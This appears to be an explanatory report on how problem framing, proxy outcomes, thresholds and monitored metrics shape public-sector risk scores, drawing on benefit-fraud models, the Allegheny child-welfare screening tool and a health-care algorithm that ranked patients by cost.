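# How Problem Framing and Outcome Metrics Decide What an Algorithm Optimises and Which Harms Are Monitored

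## From a public goal to a risk score

A risk score is a number that ranks people or cases by the estimated chance or size of some outcome. Public bodies use risk scores to choose which benefit claims to check, which tax returns to audit, which patients to offer extra care and which reports about a child to look into first. Officials design some scores by hand, as a sum of points. Others come from a statistical model, in which a program finds the features that were associated with the outcome in past cases and uses those patterns to score each new case.

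Before anyone can train such a model, somebody has to turn a broad goal into a specific question that data can answer, a step researchers call problem formulation. In *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) compare this with the older way of making a rule, in which officials argue over criteria, such as how much a missing payslip should count compared with a recent change of address. With a predictive model, officials argue mostly over which outcome to predict, and the weight of each criterion then comes from the data. Barocas and colleagues see a benefit in this, because an agency has to state its aim, which the drafters of hand-written rules often leave vague. The drawback is that all of the agency's aims, including ones like need that are hard to quantify, must fit inside one recorded outcome.

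### The goal and the question

An imaginary benefits office could take its goal from a written statement to Parliament, in which the British welfare minister Andrew Western (2026) promised that "the right people are paid the right amount, at the right time". The office can miss that goal by paying someone too much, or by paying someone too little through its own mistake. A claimant can also leave out a fact that would have raised the payment, and a person with a right to money may never apply. Each failure suggests a different question for a model, and the choice of question affects what happens to the people it picks out. They face a demand for repayment if the model searches for overpayments, but receive a larger payment if it searches for missed entitlement.

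The way an agency sorts its figures affects which failure looks urgent. According to *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), the official statistics from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the department overpaid £9.9 billion, or 3.2% of benefit spending, in the financial year ending in 2026, and underpaid £1.2 billion, or 0.4%. Overpayments were therefore about eight times underpayments. Since the 2024 edition, the department has left out of these statistics the money that claimants miss through their own mistakes. It publishes that sum separately as "unfulfilled eligibility", which Western put at £3.7 billion. If this money were counted as underpayment, the ratio would be about two to one.

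*Unfulfilled eligibility in the benefit system* (2026) explains that DWP separates the two sets of figures because officials cannot calculate the correct amount unless people report their circumstances accurately. Still, a claimant's honest mistake counts in the headline measure if it leads to an overpayment, but not if it leaves the claimant with too little. DWP published both sets of figures on the same day and anyone can add them up, but a manager who reads only the headline will start from a different picture of what is going wrong than one who reads both.

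If the imaginary office chooses to predict which new applications will lead to an overpayment, the project no longer covers underpaid claimants or people who never applied, and better modelling cannot change that.

### The recorded outcome

No file records whether an application is truly correct. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) describe this problem using terms from the social sciences. A *construct* is something people care about but cannot record directly, such as a person's social standing or a teacher's effectiveness. A *proxy* is a recorded quantity that someone uses in its place. Income is often a proxy for social standing, although an artist with inherited wealth can have high social standing despite a tiny income. Arrests serve as a proxy for crime, although police make some false arrests and many crimes lead to no arrest. Health spending has served as a proxy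 for health need, which harmed Black patients in one much-cited American case.

In the benefits office, the construct is "something is wrong with this application", and the natural proxy is "a reviewer found an overpayment". Once adopted, this proxy becomes the *target variable*, the outcome the model is trained to predict. The *label* is its recorded value for one past case, either "overpayment found" or "none found". Barocas and colleagues observe that decision makers usually settle on a "target of convenience", an outcome for which data are already available.

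A label that looks factual can contain a good deal of judgement. Under DWP's published definitions, an overpayment counts as fraud if three conditions hold: the claimant gave wrong or incomplete information or failed to report a change, the claimant could reasonably be expected to understand the effect on the payment, and there is evidence or suspicion of fraudulent intent. Without any such evidence or suspicion, wrong information counts as claimant error. If the department caused the mistake through delay or a wrong assessment, it is an official error. A model trained on "fraud" would therefore be predicting, in part, whom the office's reviewers had suspected. Even the broader label "overpaid" depends on a decision about what to include. The department's headline figure for overpayments of Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, is £660 million. That excludes a further £1,030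 million paid to people whom the department would not expect to have known that they should report a change.

*Validity* is whether a measure captures what it is meant to. Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is always a matter of degree, and they pair it with *reliability*, which is whether the measure gives the same result twice when the construct has not changed. Their example of poor reliability is Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. Human Rights Watch reported that the system added up a claimant's wages over a rolling one-month window, so two monthly payments of £1,000 could fall inside one window. The claimant then appeared to earn £2,000 a month and received less benefit. The developers might have caught the fault before any claimant did if they had moved the window by a few days and compared the results.

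For validity, Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects, and each gives the benefits office something to check:

- *Face validity*: do the labels look plausible to an experienced caseworker?
- *Content validity*: does "overpayment found" cover everything that "wrong payment" means, and nothing else? It does not, since underpayments are missing.
- *Convergent validity*: do the labels agree with a measure that people already have good grounds to trust, such as a careful check of randomly chosen claims?
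- *Discriminant validity*: do the labels partly record something else, such as how complicated a household's income is?
- *Predictive validity*: do the labels go together with other facts that ought to accompany a wrong payment but played no part in making the label?
- *Hypothesis validity*: do the labels bear out what there is good reason to believe about wrong payments?
- *Consequential validity*: what happens to people, and to the office itself, once staff act on the measure?

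Two scores that both rely on arrest records will tend to agree, so their agreement is weak evidence that either measures crime accurately. High accuracy on new test cases does not establish validity either, because the test labels come from the same source as the training labels. A model can predict very accurately which files reviewers will mark as overpaid even if those marks are poor evidence of who was overpaid.

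### Records, objective and threshold

The office next gathers its training records. It has labels only for the applications that someone chose to check, and an empty field may mean that the claim was sound or that nobody checked it. The national statistics avoid this problem by using a sample of claims that a specialist team checks for accuracy, but this is slow and expensive. The office also has to choose an *objective*, the quantity that the system or the agency tries to maximise or minimise. The modellers might want to minimise wrong predictions, which can favour an application with a small but nearly certain error, while the managers want to save money, which can favour one with a large but merely possible error.

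The model then gives every application a score, and somebody must set a *threshold*, the score above which staff act on a case. Barocas and colleagues show that the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If wrongly flagging a sound application does as much harm as missing a faulty one, the office should flag any application whose estimated chance of a problem exceeds one half. If a wrong flag does more harm, the threshold should be higher. In practice, the number of reviewers may determine the threshold. Suppose the imaginary office receives 1,000 applications, of which 70 have a real problem, and has enough reviewers to look at 100. It flags the 100 with the highest scores, and 40 of those have a real problem.

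| | Real problem | No problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 870 | 900 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The 60 applications that the office flagged although nothing was wrong are *false positives*, and the 30 that it let through although something was wrong are *false negatives*. The *hit rate*, which statisticians call precision, is the share of flags that prove right. Here it is 40 out of 100, or 40%. This is a useful score by ordinary standards, since checking 100 applications at random would have found about seven problems.

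The 60 people wrongly flagged can sound like many or few, depending on the denominator. They make up 60% of everyone the office flagged and 6.5% of the 930 blameless applicants. A manager can truthfully report that the system wrongly flags 6.5% of blameless applicants, and a lawyer can truthfully say that most of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. Anyone who reads an "error rate" in a report on a risk score needs to ask what the number is a share of and whether it differs between groups.

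Accuracy, the share of all cases that the system sorts correctly, is an even worse guide when problems are rare. Here the office gets 910 of 1,000 applications right, or 91%. If it flagged nobody, it would get 930 right, or 93%, but find no problems. Barocas and colleagues make the same point with a rule that always predicts that a person will not die in traffic in the coming year, which is useless even though it is right for nearly everyone.

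The last choice in the chain is the *monitored outcomes*, the effects an agency measures regularly once a system is in use. The 40 correct flags will almost certainly appear in a monthly report, together with the money they saved. The 30 missed problems will appear only if the office also checks some applications it did not flag. The report may list the 60 blameless applicants as "no further action". It will record how long they waited for their money, or whether some gave up, only if somebody asked for those figures when the system was set up.

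### How the question shifts on the way

Unlike an imaginary office, which can take these decisions in order, real teams go back and forth between them, and the question changes as they go. Passi and Barocas (2019) describe this in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*. For six months in 2017, one of them worked as a data scientist in the central team of a large American e-commerce company and gathered more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of field notes.

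The project in the study belonged to a subsidiary that sold car dealers the details of people who wanted to buy a car on credit but had poor or short credit histories. Managers wanted to improve the quality of these "leads" so that dealers would keep paying for them. Staff disagreed about what made a lead good, and eventually defined a good lead as someone a given dealer would agree to finance. The task then became matching people with dealers. But few dealers told the company whom they had approved, and the rest had little incentive to start.

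So the team used the data it had, a rough credit score range for about a tenth of the leads. Market analysis and word of mouth in the business suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so the team tried to predict whether a person's score was above 500. Too many people fell between 476 and 525, where the models did at best slightly better than chance. Free outside data did not help. The team could not tell whether paid data would be any better without buying it, and decided against it. Two months later the company halted the project.

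By that time a credit score stood in for a dealer's decision, which stood in for the chance of getting finance, which stood in for the quality of a lead. Passi and Barocas call this a "chain of proxies". When a business analyst explained to them why the project had failed, he talked about how hard it was to tell one low credit score from another, and no longer about what makes a good lead.

Passi and Barocas compare the two versions for fairness, and neither is clearly better. Matching would have given most people some chance with some dealer, but it would also have repeated the dealers' past preferences and prejudices. A cutoff at 500 would have excluded everyone below it, but it might have brought dealers applicants they usually passed over. Passi and Barocas therefore hold that fairness depends as much on how the problem is formulated as on the model. Someone who tested only the finished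 product for bias would never compare the team's formulation with the one it dropped. The team chose based on the available data, the cost of getting more, and the needs of the business, without debating the choice in moral terms.

Drawing on earlier work by Barocas and the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, they also explain how the choice of target variable alone can disadvantage a group. The outcome may be correlated with a protected characteristic, such as race or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. The records may measure the outcome less accurately for some people than for others, and the usual tests will not reveal this fault because developers test the model against the same records. Or the outcome may be harder to predict for one group from the available data, so the model makes more mistakes about its members.

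This is one project in one private company, and it never went live, so the argument about fairness rests on reasoning, not measured harm. The drift has turned up elsewhere, though. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists in education and health care about how they had built their target variables. They weighed a target's validity against how easy it was to predict and explain, whether it would work in other settings, and what resources it would need. One interviewee set out to predict diabetes complications through heart disease, found that too hard, and switched to kidney function.

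Several interviewees set a fixed minimum for predictive performance but compromised on validity. One required a score of at least 0.7 on a common scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. Validity has no equally simple number, which probably explains the difference. Another interviewee's model for coeliac disease predicted test results well, but the interviewee abandoned it after realising that doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, whereas the clinic would have used the model on everyone who came in. The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks and none worked in a benefits office, so the study is too narrow to show how common these habits are in government. The findings do suggest that many practitioners will have started from the data before they encounter advice like Jacobs and Wallach's, which starts from the construct.

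Barocas and colleagues distinguish a target that fits the goal badly from a goal that is itself open to objection. If the managers of the benefits office only want to spend less, "overpayment found" may suit them. A critic who complains that it ignores underpaid claimants is objecting to the goal, so a more careful proxy will not resolve the complaint.

### Who appears in the records

These choices often harm marginalised groups. This report follows the glossary of the European Institute for Gender Equality, which defines them as groups at risk of multiple discrimination because of the interplay of characteristics such as sex, age, ethnicity, disability, education or income. A person can belong to several of these groups, and according to the glossary, even being perceived as a member raises the risk.

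People in these groups tend to have more records in public files because they deal more with public bodies that demand information. A family that pays privately for childcare and counselling creates no public file on either. The law professors Gilman and Green (2018) note in *The Surveillance Gap* that Americans who rely on public benefits must hand over personal details far more routinely than wealthier people, who can afford to protect their privacy. Nextgov's *The Dark Side of Big Data* (2016), which draws on an interview with Gilman, mentions places where food stamp applicants had to be fingerprinted and take drug tests. In *Automating Inequality*, Virginia Eubanks describes a cycle in which agencies collect more data on poor people and migrants when they claim benefits, use health care or cross a border, and then use those data to single them out for further scrutiny.

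But some people leave little or no data trail. Gilman and Green write mainly about undocumented migrants, day labourers and homeless people who hardly figure in official data and whose needs policymakers therefore overlook. They conclude that marginalised people are seen "too much or too little". A working group that advised the US Census Bureau on how to count the people censuses usually miss recommended against relying on administrative records and commercial databases, because racial disparities in those sources might make the undercount worse. These accounts are American, and the balance between too much and too little data will differ in countries where everyone appears in a population register. In any country, though, a benefits office that trains a model on its own files will have plenty of data on families who have claimed for years and almost none on people who are entitled to claim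 but never have.

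## Deciding what the problem is and whether to predict anything

The imaginary benefits office decided to predict overpayments, but it could have described the same wrong payments in other ways. Here are four descriptions and the system each would lead to.

| The problem is that... | Who or what gets a score | What staff then do | Harm that shows up in the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| claimants commit fraud | Claimants and their applications | Hold back money, interview the claimant, demand repayment | Public money lost to dishonest claims |
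| the rules are confusing | Questions, forms and letters, if anything | Rewrite the form, send reminders, ask for less | Honest mistakes, whoever loses by them |
| the agency makes errors | The agency's own decisions | Correct the decision, pay arrears, retrain staff | Underpayments, delays and debts that the agency caused |
| people miss out on money they are due | Households that claim too little or nothing | Write, phone or pay automatically | Unclaimed money and the hardship that goes with it |

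Suppose a cleaner whose hours change every week reports her wages to the benefits office ten days late. If the office is looking for fraud, its model may link irregular earnings to overpayments, and staff will withhold her money while they investigate. If managers suspect that the rules are causing late reports, they will count how many people with irregular hours report late, and may find that the deadline falls before most employers issue payslips. An office worried about its own errors will check whether its computer added up her wages correctly. An office looking for missed entitlement may notice that she pays for childcare and has never claimed help with it.

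A false positive harms a claimant far more in a search for fraud, where she goes without money although she did nothing wrong, than in a search for missed entitlement, where she gets a letter she did not need. If the rules are the problem, the office may not need a model. A simple count will show which question on the form people get wrong, and a better form helps everyone who fills it in.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

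Child protection also has rival framings, and Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has built models for two of them. Hello Baby helps the county decide which families to offer early support. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps staff decide which families to investigate after someone reports a child to the hotline. *AI Mismatches* (2025) compares the two. A false positive from the screening tool can contribute to the unjust separation of a parent and child, and a false negative can contribute to a child's death. Moderate-quality data is enough for Hello Baby, because a family selected by mistake only receives an offer of help.

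State law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse or severe neglect. For other reports of neglect, a call screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor approves. Before the tool came into use in August 2016, screeners could look up a family's past contact with child protection, the courts and other services, but they had little guidance on using those records and almost never learned how their decisions had turned out (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, 2023). They relied heavily on the type of maltreatment the caller alleged, according to Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), the technical report on version 2.

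The first version predicted the chance that an investigated child would enter foster care within two years, and the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. Version 2 followed in December 2018, and the description that Allegheny County (2019) published afterwards mentions only foster care. The predictors also changed. Version 2 left out some benefit records because their format had changed, while versions 1 and 3 included diagnoses of mental and behavioural disorders.

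"Risk" therefore means the chance that the authorities will later remove a child from the family. This is better than an arbitrary proxy, because a court orders a removal only after someone has examined the family. But the tool is meant to assess harm to a child, and removal records miss unreported harm and include removals that may have been unnecessary. The tool can also partly influence the outcome it predicts, because a high score makes an investigation more likely and an investigation can lead to removal. The county limits this effect by hiding the score from investigators.

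In 2023 Gerchick and colleagues published an audit of the tool with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation. *The Devil is in the Details* argues that choices the developers had regarded as technical were policy decisions. One is how a family gets its label. The model estimates a probability for each child and converts it into a score from 1 to 20, with each score covering about 5% of the children in the test data. Screeners see only the highest score in the household or a single label. If any child scores 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, the label is "high risk", and staff must investigate unless a supervisor overrides the rule. In a hypothetical example from the audit, a family has children aged 5, 10 and 15 who score 5, 10 and 18. The report concerns the youngest, who has the lowest score, but the whole household is labelled high risk.

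Under this rule, 33% of Black households in the audit data would have received the high-risk label, compared with 20% of other households. Household size does not explain the gap. The label also suggests more certainty than is justified, since fewer than half of the children with the top score are later removed from their homes.

The auditors then retrained the model without some of its data. Leaving out juvenile probation records lowered its AUC, the usual 0.5-to-1 measure of ranking, from 0.739 to 0.737. Among families with such a record, the share labelled high risk fell by more than 10%. Removing the behavioural health records, or the predictors that permanently mark someone as having been on benefits or in jail, lowered AUC by less than 0.01. In the data, 65% of Black households had a jail marker, compared with 40% of other households. Because AUC averages over all families, such a small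 drop does not prove that the smaller model would miss no child in danger, but it does make it hard to defend these data as necessary for accuracy.

Two of the tool's developers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, defend it in their study with Rittenhouse, which compares screeners who have the score with screeners before 2016. Before the tool, the investigation rate was 10.9 percentage points higher for reports about Black children than for reports about white children. The tool narrowed this gap by 2.0 points, or 19%. Among families with the same score, it removed 46% of the remaining gap. Racial gaps at later stages shrank more. Among investigated families, the gap in opening a case fell by 87% and the gap in removals within three months fell by 80%.

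Allegheny County (2024) lists this study with two others and finds "striking alignment" between them. One is an evaluation from Stanford University, in which the tool eliminated 32% of the gap in investigations and all of the gap in removals within six months. Two of the three studies use data from the same county, so the agreement is less impressive than it sounds. A gap can also close because one group is investigated more, rather than because the other is investigated less. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that the tool seems to have increased investigations of high-scoring white families, and they make no claim about whether families are better off as a result.

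The two sides also use different baselines. The ACLU audit cites Cheng and colleagues, who found that screeners' own judgement left smaller racial gaps than strictly following the score would have. The developers answer that nobody intended the tool to work without people. Both findings can be true, because screeners using the tool may treat families more equally than screeners did before it was introduced, and more equally than the tool would alone.

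Allegheny County still uses its Family Screening Tool. The county's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gave the tool's aim as more accurate and consistent decisions, whereas the county's current page on the tool gives a "singular goal of improving child safety". WESA (2023), a Pittsburgh radio station, reported that the US Justice Department had taken an interest in the tool's effect on disabled parents, and that a lawyer had filed a complaint for a father with an intellectual disability whose daughter was in foster care. Oregon stopped using a similar tool and California abandoned plans for one, both partly because of concerns about race.

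### Against predictive optimisation

The Allegheny tool is one of eight systems that *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines in detail. The paper defines predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person. This definition excludes hand-written eligibility rules and models that direct police to a neighbourhood. The paper argues that seven flaws follow from the steps of building any such system.

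1. A good prediction can lead to a poor decision. A student may be likely to drop out because the family is moving to another city, and tutoring will not change that. The decision can also alter the outcome, as when a high bail amount makes reoffending more likely.
2. The target variable differs from the construct. Social scientists live with this when they study averages, but here the mismatch falls on an individual.
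3. The training data differ from the people whom the agency scores. One bail tool drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions, yet in some places that used it violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those data. Courts there detained too many people.
4. Nobody can predict social outcomes very accurately. Researchers with thousands of facts about each child in a long-running study could not predict the children's wellbeing well, and complex models did about as well as simple ones with a few variables.
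5. Errors fall unevenly on different groups. Where an outcome is more common in one group than another, a score whose probabilities are correct for both will generally produce unequal rates of false positives. Adjusting the model leaves the causes of the difference in place.
6. People need a way to contest a decision, but explanations, corrections and appeals use up the savings that the system promised. In Allegheny a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families, who had no means of finding out.
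7. People change their behaviour in response to a score. A hostile neighbour can raise a family's score in Allegheny with nuisance calls, and parents who fear being flagged may stop asking for help.

Wang and colleagues looked for all seven flaws in all eight systems and found at least partial evidence in every case. Much of that evidence is circumstantial or comes from similar systems, partly because companies publish so little. Their main conclusion is that an agency should treat such a system as illegitimate until its developers have shown how it avoids the flaws, so that civil society doesn't have to prove harm each time. They expect more justification from governments than from companies, and more for systems that impose a burden, such as detention, than for those that offer an opportunity.

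They also suggest that an agency with too few places could instead hold a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, or give priority to broad categories, as American states did with the first COVID-19 vaccines. Officials put older people and health workers first, and anyone could understand the order, argue about it and roughly work out when their turn would come. The age groups still relied on a prediction about who was likely to die, so categories can involve prediction even when nobody scores individuals.

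Caseworkers share several of these flaws, since they also judge by imperfect signs, cannot foresee the future and may be hard to challenge. Wang and colleagues partly accept this, but reply that a model applies one fixed answer to everyone, while officials can keep arguing about values as they decide. The gap between a prediction and a good decision weakens the case for a risk score most, because it would remain even if the score were perfectly accurate and fair.

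### Interventions instead of predictions

*Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2017) traces that gap through a century of risk assessment in American criminal justice. The first assessments, in the 1920s, were clinical judgements meant to find the right treatment for an offender. From the 1970s, they were replaced by statistical scores based on age and criminal record, which predict reoffending well but which no programme can change. A high score could therefore help a judge decide whom not to release, but was little help in making release safer. Later tools added factors that can change, such as work and drug use, but their designers still chose the factors by regression, which finds what correlates with reoffending, whether or not it is a cause.

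A factor can predict an outcome without causing it, so a programme that targets that factor may not change the outcome. If heavy policing of an area leads to more arrests and also makes residents resent the police, resentment will predict arrest. But a course that reduces resentment will not reduce arrests, because the policing continues.

An agency can correctly identify a cause of a problem and still not know where help will do the most good. Suppose a support programme lowers each family's chance of a crisis from 60% to 55% in one group of 100 families, and from 30% to 10% in another group of 100. If the agency can help only one group and ranks families by risk, it will choose the first and prevent about 5 crises. If it ranks them by how much the programme lowers their risk, it will choose the second and prevent about 20.

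To find the second kind of ranking, Barabas and colleagues want researchers to test interventions, ideally by giving them to randomly chosen people and comparing the results with everyone else's. They would use machine learning only to suggest what to test. They cite a trial in Philadelphia in which light supervision in the community reduced new crime among low-risk offenders more than intensive supervision did. Such trials are rare. One survey found that only 16% of evaluations of criminal justice programmes used random assignment. Agencies lack money for trials, and some people object to withholding a service from a vulnerable control group, although medicine has rules for doing this ethically.

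The Philadelphia trial also shows a use for prediction, because somebody first had to identify the low-risk offenders. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) looks for such common ground by treating a prediction system as a policy intervention and examining its effects.

### The case for prediction

Anyone who rejects a score has to compare it with what the office would do otherwise. In Allegheny, that was a hurried screener with hundreds of facts on a screen and no feedback. The best evidence that a score can improve on this is a randomised trial in a Colorado county. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite its finding that when workers had access to a similar score, fewer children went to hospital with injuries and racial differences in contact with child protection narrowed. *Better Together?* (2025) shows that the workers' screen displayed the chance of removal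 at each score. Injury is a much better test of success than removal, because the agency does not decide whether a child is injured.

A score can help only if staff use it sensibly. Screeners in Allegheny made decisions closer to the tool's recommendations after it was introduced, but they were less likely to follow it when the technical fault had produced a wrong score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they said that it gave too much weight to history and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision to match it. When staff treat a tool this way, both its harms and its benefits may be smaller than critics and developers expect.

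Agencies also have reason to predict when they cannot help everyone, because they have to choose and ranking people by risk seems fairer than first come, first served. Kleinberg and colleagues, whose paper Wang and colleagues answer, say that some choices need only a forecast. Whether to carry an umbrella, for example, depends on whether it will rain, and the umbrella has no effect on the weather. They propose using predicted deaths to decide which older Americans should receive hip and knee replacements. Postponing surgery for the riskiest 10% would avoid 10,512 operations on people who soon die, but would also delay 38,533 operations on people who would have lived. Nearly four in five of those postponed would have waited because of a wrong forecast. The forecast also does not measure how much each patient would have gained from a new joint.

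Strict ranking can also widen the relative disparity between groups when resources become scarcer, as Moon and Guha (2026) show mathematically in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*. Suppose 300 families need housing, half from group A and half from group B, and officials sort them into three tiers of 100. Group A has 80 families in the top tier, 50 in the middle and 20 at the bottom, while group B has 20, 50 and 80. With 200 homes, the agency houses 87% of group A and 47% of group B, so families in A are about 1.9 times as likely to get one. With only 100 homes, the figures fall to 53% and 13%, and the ratio rises to 4, although the gap remains 40 percentage points. This happens even if the tiers reflect need perfectly and officials treat everyone within a tier alike. A human ranking would have the same effect, so this is an argument for reserving places across tiers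 or finding more homes, not against models as such.

The losses that agencies want to prevent are also real. *The Feds Turn to Big Data to Fight Fraud* (Weidinger, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cites an improper payment rate of 36% in the pandemic's temporary federal unemployment programme. In child protection, a missed case can be fatal. Focal News' *Kentucky Child Welfare Screen-Outs Leave Kids at Risk, Records Show* (November 2026) reports that dozens of children died or nearly died after officials had dismissed earlier reports about them. Figures like these show that doing nothing causes harm, but not whether a score for each person would have caught the cases, or whether a basic identity check or more staff would have done as well.

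### Doing nothing, checking everyone and the options between

DWP justifies using a risk score by rejecting two extremes. New claimants of Universal Credit can ask for an advance, a loan against benefit they have not yet received. A model scores these requests, and staff review those with the highest risk before deciding whether to pay. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) states that the department cannot do nothing while fraudsters steal from it. The department could instead make everyone prove all their circumstances before receiving an advance, but it says this would be inefficient and would burden honest claimants. It concludes that it should use machine learning to find the riskiest requests.

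Both rejections are reasonable. DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in the year to March 2025, and estimates that fraud and error came to between zero and £60 million. The upper figure is about £43 per advance. Fully checking everyone would lose money if it cost more than this per advance, unless it also stopped losses that existing controls already prevent. Those losses may be large, since DWP credits the model with helping to more than halve the problem.

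The argument leaves out the options between the extremes, so it does not show that a model is the best choice. DWP could verify one fact for everyone, such as whether the bank account belongs to the claimant. It could check a random share of requests, or use a short published rule, such as having staff review every request above a certain sum. It could pay a small part at once and the rest after a check. It could also shorten the wait for the first ordinary payment, which is why many people need an advance. The document mentions other fraud controls but compares the model only with a random sample, and the model was about three times as successful at finding fraud. A simple rule would probably also do better than a random sample, so comparing the model with such a rule would be more useful.

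### Would a prediction change what anyone does?

Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, want agencies to discuss and record whether a predictive task is legitimate before they build anything. An office can begin with a few practical questions, and a poor answer to any of them may be enough to stop the project:

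- What will staff do for a person with a high score that they will not do for a person with a low one? If they would do the same for both, the score has no use.
- Is the action cheap and harmless enough to offer to everyone? Reminders help defendants turn up in court, and a court can send them to all defendants without predicting who will forget.
- Has anyone tested whether the action works, and for whom? If it works best for people at moderate risk, a ranking by risk will send it to the wrong people.
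- Do staff have the time, money and authority to act on the score? A model that finds 500 families in need of housing is of little help to an agency with no homes to offer.
- What would the score tell staff that they do not already know, and would they change a decision because of it? An office can find out by asking them to decide a sample of old cases twice, first without the score and then with it.
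- How does the score compare with a simple rule, a random check or a lottery, on the same cases and with the same number of staff?
- If the score is wrong about someone, who will notice, and can that person correct it before losing money or a child?

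## Choosing the outcome to predict

An agency that has good reasons to predict something must still choose which recorded outcome its model will predict. Two outcomes can both look like sensible proxies for the same goal yet put different people at the top of a ranking. The best-documented case is an American health programme that was meant to find the patients with the greatest need but ranked them by how much their care was likely to cost.

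### A care programme that ranked patients by cost

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for people with complicated illnesses. Enrolled patients get a team of dedicated nurses and extra appointments with their primary care doctor. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

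Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one of the largest of these tools. They had its input data, its scores, and the patients' later bills and medical records. Outside researchers seldom get all of this because most such software is proprietary.

The patients came from the primary care practices of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. All had insurance, and 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the next. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme. For those above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

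Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients who had the same score to find out whether the score measured need. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Judging by earlier medical studies, the difference in blood sugar alone corresponds to a difference of about 30% in mortality.

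However, the score predicted spending about equally well for both groups. Black patients in the top 5% of scores went on to cost $35,541 on average, and white patients $34,059. Anyone who tested the software for bias by comparing predicted with actual costs would have passed it.

Both results hold because American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. For the same number of chronic illnesses, a Black patient's care cost $1,801 less per year, so an accurate forecast of cost had to underestimate Black patients' need for care. More of the money spent on Black patients went on emergency visits and dialysis, and less on specialists and surgery. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research for possible reasons: poorer patients may struggle to get to a clinic or find time away from work and children, some Black patients distrust the health system, and some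 doctors treat Black patients differently.

Looking only at average costs and scores would have hidden the problem. Black patients at this hospital cost an average of $8,442 a year, 12% more than white patients at $7,540, and their average score was slightly higher. But they had 58% more chronic illnesses.

### An example with ten patients

Suppose two groups, A and B, each have five patients, with needs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Care costs $10,000 per unit of need in group A and 30% less in group B. The programme has four places, and its model predicts each patient's costs exactly.

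| Need | Cost in group A | Cost in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $50,000 | $35,000 |
| 4 | $40,000 | $28,000 |
| 3 | $30,000 | $21,000 |
| 2 | $20,000 | $14,000 |
| 1 | $10,000 | $7,000 |

If the programme ranks patients by need, it takes the patients with needs of 5 and 4 from both groups, so each group gets two places. If it ranks them by cost, group A gets three places. The A patient with a need of 3, who will cost $30,000, displaces the B patient with a need of 4, who will cost $28,000. A more accurate model can't fix this, because the model already predicts cost without error.

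The damage depends on the number of places and the size of the spending gap. With two places, ranking by cost would exclude everyone in group B, since the A patient with a need of 4 costs more than the B patient with a need of 5. With six places, both rankings would pick the same six people. If care in group B cost only 20% less, the B patient with a need of 4 would cost $32,000 and keep their place. In a real programme, though, thousands of patients may be close to the cut-off, and even a small gap will displace some of them.

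### What other targets would have done

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect of the gap with a simulation. They took a white patient just above the cut-off and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic illnesses. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those the hospital would automatically select rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

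A new model is unlikely to produce a gain of that size, because the simulation swapped patients according to illnesses recorded during the year, which a real model would have to predict. A second experiment is closer to what a developer could achieve. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the hospital's data, changing only the target variable. One model predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would be active that year. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

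| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

On each of the three outcomes, the best and worst models differ by less than five percentage points, but the Black share of selected patients nearly doubles between the first row and the last. Even a manager who mainly wants to save money has little reason to insist on predicting total cost. Care management works mostly by preventing medical crises, and Obermeyer and colleagues note that it increases some other spending, such as on primary care. The chronic conditions model does almost as well as the total cost model on the avoidable costs that care management might reduce.

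The doctors who reviewed the scores did little to correct them. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. If the doctors had picked the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores, the share would have been 26.9%.

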